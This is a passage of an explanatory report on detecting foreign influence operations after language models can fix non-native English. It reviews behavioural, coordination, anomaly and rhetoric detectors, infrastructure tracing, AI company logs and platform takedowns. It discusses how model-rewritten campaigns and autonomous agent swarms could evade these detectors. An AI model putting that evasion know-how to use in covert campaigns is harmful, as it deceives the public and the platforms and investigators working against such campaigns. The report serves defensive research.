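This kind of study would produce a collection of accounts that fooled experienced investigators and notes on why others failed, and an operator could learn from both. Trials in more dangerous fields already have ways to handle such material. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publication before authorising it. Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended tiered access, which gives approved researchers more detail than the public.

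For a test of tells, the public report could safely include the design, the number and background of the writers, the tools in each arm, the detection rates and their margins of error. Platforms and governments need these to judge how much they can still rely on language. The following should go only to approved researchers and to the platforms and AI companies that could act on it:

- the instructions that writers gave to the model, especially those whose accounts went undetected;
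- the investigators' notes alongside the posts they refer to, which would amount to a list of corrections;
- the detection software and its exact threshold, since an operator could test drafts against it until they passed;
- rankings of named models by how well they hide a writer's origin.

The volunteers need protection too. Their posts and first languages could identify them, and Russian or Iranian citizens might get into trouble if a collection of their fake American accounts leaked.

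Outsiders cannot check the parts of a study that are kept secret. One of the interviewed experts complained that companies' reports often leave unclear whether participants in an uplift study had a day or a week. Such details would not help an operator, so safety is not a reason to omit them. The researchers should also agree with an independent board on what to withhold before they know the results. Otherwise, a company whose model proved very good at disguising foreign writers could declare the finding too dangerous to publish.

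## Detection that does not depend on bad writing

A language model can correct the English in a fake account's posts, but that does not change when the account posts, which accounts it reposts or who registered the website it links to. Investigators relied on this kind of evidence for most exposures before language models, and researchers have since built software that looks for it automatically. Better writing does not directly defeat these methods, but each has weaknesses, and a model can help operators exploit some of them.

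### How an account behaves

Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Influence Campaigns in the Age of LLMs*, set out to identify Russian accounts on Twitter without using any of the text they had posted. The data came from discussion of the 2016 US election. It included 342 accounts that the US Congress had listed as belonging to the Internet Research Agency, and 1,981 accounts of ordinary users. The method has four steps:

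1. Software turns each account's history into a sequence of pairs. Each pair combines something the account did (post, repost, reply to or mention somebody, or stay silent) with the feedback it received (a repost, a reply or mention, or nothing).
2. It cuts the sequence into stretches of equal length, such as 200 pairs. A neural network suited to sequences learns to tell the agency's stretches from those of ordinary users.
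3. It gives each account a Troll Score, which is the share of the account's stretches that the network classifies as a troll's.
4. It flags accounts whose score is above a threshold.

An account has a Troll Score of 0.8 if 400 of its 500 stretches look like a troll's. About 80% of the agency's accounts scored at least that high, while 95% of ordinary accounts scored close to zero.

The method is based on the idea that someone paid to push a message will keep posting regardless of the response, whereas replies and reposts may encourage an ordinary user to post more. The results fit this idea. The network's AUC on individual stretches of activity was about 82% when it was given only the accounts' own actions, and 99% when it was also given the feedback they received.

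AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that software gives a randomly chosen operation account a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Suppose two operation accounts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two ordinary accounts score 0.5 and 0.1. The operation account scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 75%. AUC does not depend on how rare operation accounts are, so software with a high AUC can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags on a whole platform.

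For whole accounts, the Troll Score did worse than methods that used the text. The table gives the AUC of each method on the 2016 accounts and on a second set from the 2020 election. The second set contained 400 ordinary users and 145 accounts from operations linked mainly to Iran, Cuba and Uganda.

| Method | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Troll Score | 90.5% | 80.1% |
| Earlier method based on behaviour | 89.1% | 81.8% |
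| Text-based method by Addawood and colleagues | 99.8% | 98.3% |
| Text-based method by Im and colleagues | 99.7% | 96.9% |

Ezzeddine and colleagues think the text-based methods did so well in 2016 because Russian speakers misuse English in recognisable ways. If they are right, a model that corrects the English would remove much of the advantage, but they did not test those methods on corrected posts. Editing also leaves most topics and names unchanged, and these accounted for much of the extra suspicion of Russian users in the 2019 Reddit experiment. The text-based scores would probably fall, though perhaps not as low as 90%.

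Behavioural methods need accounts with a history. The researchers included only accounts with at least ten actions of their own and ten responses from others, which would exclude Secondary Infektion's single-use accounts. The method was also worse at detecting trolls who interacted with other users. Most of the agency's accounts posted or reposted regardless of feedback, but about 6% were in a group that often replied to or mentioned others. In that group, 60% had a Troll Score below 0.8, compared with about 20% of the rest.

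Holding conversations takes time and good English, and a language model reduces the need for both. An operator who uses a model to answer strangers all day may therefore become harder to recognise by behaviour as well as by grammar. The 2016 and 2020 data cannot show whether this happens, because those operators worked before ChatGPT existed.

### Accounts that act together

Other software compares accounts with one another. According to *Beyond Disinformation* (2026), this approach assumes that real users behave somewhat differently from one another online, so a group of accounts that behave alike deserves a closer look. Covert accounts may avoid following one another, so *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) recommends looking for shared actions instead of declared friendships.

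The software first connects every account to the items it has shared, such as links, hashtags or reposts. It then connects any two accounts that shared the same items, often counting only items they shared close together in time. Repeated matches give a connection more weight. Finally, it discards the weak connections and looks for dense clusters among the rest.

Suppose four accounts each share four links:

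| Account | Links shared |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| C | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| D | 5, 6, 7, 8 |

Each pair among A, B and C has three links in common. D has one link in common with B and one with C. If the software ignores connections based on a single link, A, B and C form a cluster without D.

Whether the cluster is suspicious depends on how easily it could arise by chance. Suppose every account picks four links at random from 1,000 equally popular ones. There are 41,417,124,750 possible sets of four, and 3,985 of them share at least three links with A's. The chance that a given account matches A this closely is therefore about one in 10 million.

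Two accounts can match this closely by luck. A platform with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs, and around 48,000 of them would match this closely by chance. Larger groups are much better evidence, because chance alone would produce about 390 groups of three in which every pair matches, but only about two such groups of four.

Some links are more popular than others, so coincidental sharing is more common than it would be if all links were equally popular. Thousands of strangers may share the same front-page story within an hour. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) handles this by shuffling the connections between accounts and items. Comparing the real network with the shuffled ones gives the probability that two accounts would be so similar by chance. The method also combines several kinds of similarity, which helps when no single one is conclusive.

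A low probability of coincidence does not establish deception. If a trade union asks its members to share a petition at noon, their accounts will form a dense cluster because they are coordinating. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) also notes that some coordinated patterns have nothing to do with manipulation. Investigators still have to find out whether the people behind the accounts are who they claim to be.

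Fast forwarding is not conclusive evidence of an influence campaign. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran. Half of all forwarded messages appeared within roughly two hours of the original, and one in ten within about two minutes. A rule that flagged messages forwarded within two minutes would catch a lot of normal activity on such a platform.

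### Campaigns that never repeat themselves

Software that detects coordination worked well on operations that copied and pasted, but a model can word the same message differently for every account. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested how this affects detection by adding model-written campaigns to their real Telegram data. They knew which messages belonged to the campaigns, whereas researchers who study real operations usually rely on the accounts that platforms happened to catch.

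Software that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting failed once the campaigns varied those features. A method that compared the meaning of messages did better. It found campaigns that posted a lot, including some that spread one message in several languages, but it missed the quiet ones. It also produced more false positives for some political perspectives than for others. Channels run by people who sincerely share an opinion often post similar messages, so a platform that relied on this method could wrongly accuse one side of a debate more often than the other.

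The researchers also built a simulated Telegram in which models ran all the channels. Every detector failed there because the simulated channels' ordinary messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones, so a campaign of similar messages did not stand out. Detection tests in other simulations populated by models may be unreliable for the same reason.

Operators could also have autonomous agents run the accounts. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Most coordination detectors look for accounts too similar to be independent. Agents with different habits, vocabularies and posting rhythms would weaken that signal, and operators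 might train them to imitate a real grassroots movement.

The threat is partly a prediction, and some evidence points the other way. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* describes earlier research in which autonomous agents, without direct human control, produced coordination patterns similar to those of real campaigns. Agents with a shared goal may therefore still be detectable by how they coordinate. They have to promote the same cause, and precautions that make them look less alike may also make the campaign slower or less focused.

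Defenders can also compare an account with its own past behaviour. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) notes that coordinated accounts have adjusted their posting intervals and language to blend in, and proposes treating such changes as a signal. People also change their habits when they move house, lose a job or become interested in politics, so this signal needs supporting evidence.

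The swarm paper recommends continuous monitoring for unusual coordination, with public audits of the results. It also suggests that platforms let users label or hide posts that probably come from a swarm. It presents these measures as ways to make attacks harder rather than impossible, since determined attackers will adapt. An advantage of focusing on coordination is that nobody has to decide whether a political opinion is true. But the paper acknowledges that real movements often act in bursts too, and that people may dismiss genuine critics as bots.

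### Searching without known examples

Ezzeddine and colleagues trained their software on known trolls, but a new operation may behave differently. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* (2026), Liu, Halder and colleagues tried to find operation accounts without labelled examples. They reasoned that such accounts are rare, so software that learns what is normal on a platform should flag them as unusual.

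Their system first learns the usual timing of posts from all the accounts together and measures how improbable each account's timing is. A language model then reads the account's posts and their times and judges whether the account belongs to an operation. The system combines the two results:

final score = timing score × exp(language model's score ÷ 0.5)

If two accounts have equally unusual timing and the language model gives one a score of 0.7 and the other 0.5, the first account's final score is about 1.5 times higher.

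The researchers tested the system on accounts that Twitter had linked to operations from Egypt, China, Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates. The average AUC was 88%. Average precision, the share of flagged accounts that belonged to an operation, was 75%. Average recall, or the true-positive rate, was 67%.

Timing accounted for most of the full system's performance. The system scored 0.72 on a measure that averages precision over all possible thresholds, compared with 0.65 for timing alone, 0.29 for the language model's judgement alone and 0.23 for random scores. Asking a language model whether an account looks like a troll is therefore a poor substitute for examining the account's behaviour, at least with the open model used here.

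Liu and colleagues also tested a simpler method that sorted accounts into two clusters and treated the smaller one as the operation. It did well on some operations, but its average AUC was only 57%. On the Chinese data, its results changed drastically with the random initialization. Operation accounts were so rare there that the method sometimes split the ordinary users into two clusters instead.

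Some features of the test probably make the main system look better than it is. The researchers used labelled accounts to choose its threshold, so it still relied partly on labels. The data also contained about 410 posts per operation account but only 65 per ordinary account, partly because it included ordinary users' posts only from days when they discussed the same topics as the operation. The researchers limited operation accounts to 100 posts a day to reduce this difference, but software that analyses timing could still have learned to recognise how the data were collected.

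As with the language tests, precision would be much lower on a whole platform. Operation accounts made up about 2% of the Chinese data, where precision was 84%. If only 100 in a million accounts belonged to an operation and the error rates stayed the same, about 3% of the flags would be correct.

### Rhetoric instead of grammar

Investigators can also search posts for persuasion strategies instead of language mistakes. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this in *X-Troll*. Experts labelled posts by whom they targeted, how they judged the target and what sort of person the writer pretended to be. A separate collection supplied examples of propaganda techniques, such as emotionally loaded words, claims that everybody already agrees, and persistent doubt about credible sources.

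The researchers used this material to train three small additions to a language model, and trained a fourth directly on accounts labelled as trolls or ordinary users. The system combines all four and highlights the phrases that most influenced its decision, so an investigator can check them. In one Russian post, it highlighted "leaders of the gangs" and "provocations".

The results use a measure called F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high:

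F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Tian and colleagues' system reached an F1 of 0.885 with full training. The added component trained directly on labelled accounts reached 0.801 alone, so the knowledge of rhetoric improved the result by about eight points. The system was weaker on unfamiliar campaigns, with an F1 of 0.65 with no examples and 0.72 with five. Its lead over the same language model with ordinary training shrank from about six points to four as the number of examples grew.

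These strategies should survive a light edit, because adding a missing "the" does not remove an accusation that opponents are gang leaders. A heavier rewrite could tone down the loaded words, but that might make the post less effective. The study did not test this. Its accounts date from before ChatGPT, and only 31 of them belonged to the Internet Research Agency.

A more serious problem is that sincere people can use the same rhetoric as paid propagandists. They also exaggerate, attack opponents and claim that everybody agrees with them. Rhetoric may still help to identify propaganda, but in one published error, the system flagged a genuine user who had written about geopolitics in abstract terms such as "human civilization".

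### Websites, servers and batches of accounts

Besides text, operators need accounts, websites and servers, which leave records. Doppelganger, a Russian operation known for copying the websites of real news organisations, left many such records. In *Writing with Invisible Ink*, Alethea, a company that investigates disinformation for businesses, describes 5,314 accounts on X and 81 websites that it found in February and March 2024.

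Most of the accounts had no original posts to examine for errors. A small group published posts, and a much larger group inserted those posts into strangers' conversations, usually without adding any text. A keyword search would miss the larger group, and so would even the best test for traces of a writer's first language.

Other signs exposed the accounts. Of the 2,087 still active in the first batch Alethea studied, 88% had creation dates in groups of 25 or more, and 545 were created within a single 24-hour period. Accounts with no followers repeatedly received about 1,300 or 2,600 reposts. Three identical posts in Ukrainian, published in the same minute, had received 8,881 reposts by the following day.

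The links were a second source of evidence. A reader who clicked on one passed through two intermediate websites before reaching a false copy of a site such as *Le Monde* or Fox News. Alethea traced an internet address used in the chain to a company registered in Britain, found no other sign that the company existed, and judged with moderate confidence that it was a shell. At least one chain ended at a website that Recorded Future, a security company, had already linked to Doppelganger. That is good evidence that the accounts belonged to the operation, and it doesn't depend on the quality of the English in the posts.

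It was harder to establish who ran the operation. Alethea thought the operators were probably working for the GRU, Russian military intelligence. Some accounts had shared links to two websites associated with InfoRos, a news agency that the US Treasury says the GRU controls. But people share links to websites they do not run. Alethea also found the network linking to an American site, and concluded that the operators did so simply because its content was useful. A Doppelganger web address that once redirected visitors to one of the InfoRos sites is stronger evidence, because someone who controlled the address had to set up the redirect.

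Press reports based on leaked documents had connected Doppelganger to the office of the Russian president. Alethea argued that the operation might serve more than one part of the government. The technical evidence was therefore better for identifying the network than for showing who sponsored it.

Infrastructure can also point to innocent people. At least one of the intermediate websites seemed to belong to an uninvolved American whose site somebody had taken over. Operators can rent new servers and register new domain names, too. X suspended many of the accounts that spread the posts, but the operators could easily replace them, and the accounts that wrote the posts tended to last longer.

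Several weak signs together can make a strong case. Bailey, in *Online Potemkin villages*, describes a network that promoted the invasion of Ukraine in several languages, first on Telegram and then on X. Bailey attributes the network to the Russian state outlet RT, based on numerous signs of coordination and a consistent pattern in the network's messages. Some signs are not independent, however, since a shared creation date and a shared server may both result from one person setting up the accounts.

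### What AI companies' logs and leaked files reveal

When an operator uses a commercial chatbot to write posts, the company that runs it can see how they were made. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of users who wrote instructions in Simplified Chinese, asking for English comments that would appear to come from Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI could see the Chinese instructions, which were not visible to readers on X.

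The operators' working language is limited evidence by itself, because a Chinese immigrant in Ohio may also write to a chatbot in Chinese. The internal reports that the group asked ChatGPT to write and edit were more revealing, because they covered how to build believable personas, reach new audiences and keep accounts from being suspended. OpenAI concluded that the users probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients in China.

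Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports a similar case from February 2026, in which a person tied to Chinese law enforcement repeatedly used ChatGPT to polish reports on "cyber special operations". In both cases, the operators exposed themselves by using the model for office work, much as Dark Clark's managers did when they used ChatGPT to report to their superiors.

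Even detailed logs may not identify the users' employer. A second group in the June report used terms common in Chinese policing and called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese expression for coordinated commenters. OpenAI still could not establish which institution the users belonged to.

The logs also covered only part of that network. Some connected accounts on X falsely claimed that hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data, but none seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI linked them to the group through their behaviour. They reposted its material, and accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours of each other. OpenAI had a stake in the case because the campaigns attacked data centres and the company itself, so outside confirmation would be especially valuable.

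AI companies can't use their logs to detect an operator who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately. OpenAI reports that China's "cyber special operations" emphasise Chinese models of this kind. Operators who use only these models would be missing from OpenAI's cases, and those who still use OpenAI's models may be less careful than average.

Leaked files can fill some of this gap, because they describe an operation from the inside, whichever model it uses. In 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University publicised documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, that described using AI to produce propaganda and direct it at particular people. GoLaxy denied running a network of bots. Such documents may reveal clients, targets and plans that no analysis of posts could recover, but a company trying to win contracts has reason to exaggerate what its product can do. Investigators still need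 to find matching accounts before concluding that a plan was carried out. Leaks are also unpredictable, so they cannot replace routine monitoring.

### What platforms see and outsiders do not

Social media companies have the most direct evidence of where an account's user is. They can see internet addresses, login patterns, devices and technical connections between accounts, none of which depend on the language of the posts. In August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Nitzberg (2026) reports in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* that 200 of these had posted about American AI and energy policy.

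Location data also has limits. The operators in OpenAI's June report used virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be somewhere else. DiResta (2026) points out in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that technical signals could make Twitter confident that a network operated from China without showing who ran it, whether the government directed it, or whether it achieved anything.

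Outside researchers used to help answer those questions. Platforms often gave them the posts from removed accounts, which they could use to look for the same operation on other sites. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, published more than 70 such analyses between 2019 and 2024. Some supported the platform's description of a network and others did not.

In October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company released data on six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections, three linked to China and three to Iran. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) received no likes. The number of tweets alone would have made the networks seem far more important than they were. The figure of 200,000 accounts on X could mislead in the same way, since only one in a thousand of them had posted about AI and energy.

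DiResta describes the August announcement as X's first public takedown in years and argues that the United States has dismantled much of its ability to investigate foreign influence. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which had passed tips about foreign propaganda to researchers, no longer exists. Its critics, including Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, say it took part in censorship by proxy during the 2020 election. DiResta helped run the research project at the centre of that accusation, so she is defending her own work. She says the project received 15 relevant tips and asked platforms to look at nine of them, and that none of the tips included a request to censor anyone.

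Outside investigators now have less evidence to work with. A model can remove many of the language errors that investigators relied on, and platforms are sharing less of the data that could replace those clues. Outsiders can still trace websites and look for clusters of accounts that act together, but they need access to enough posts to tell coordination from coincidence. Without that access, the public has to rely on what the platform says about who was behind a network and how much it mattered.
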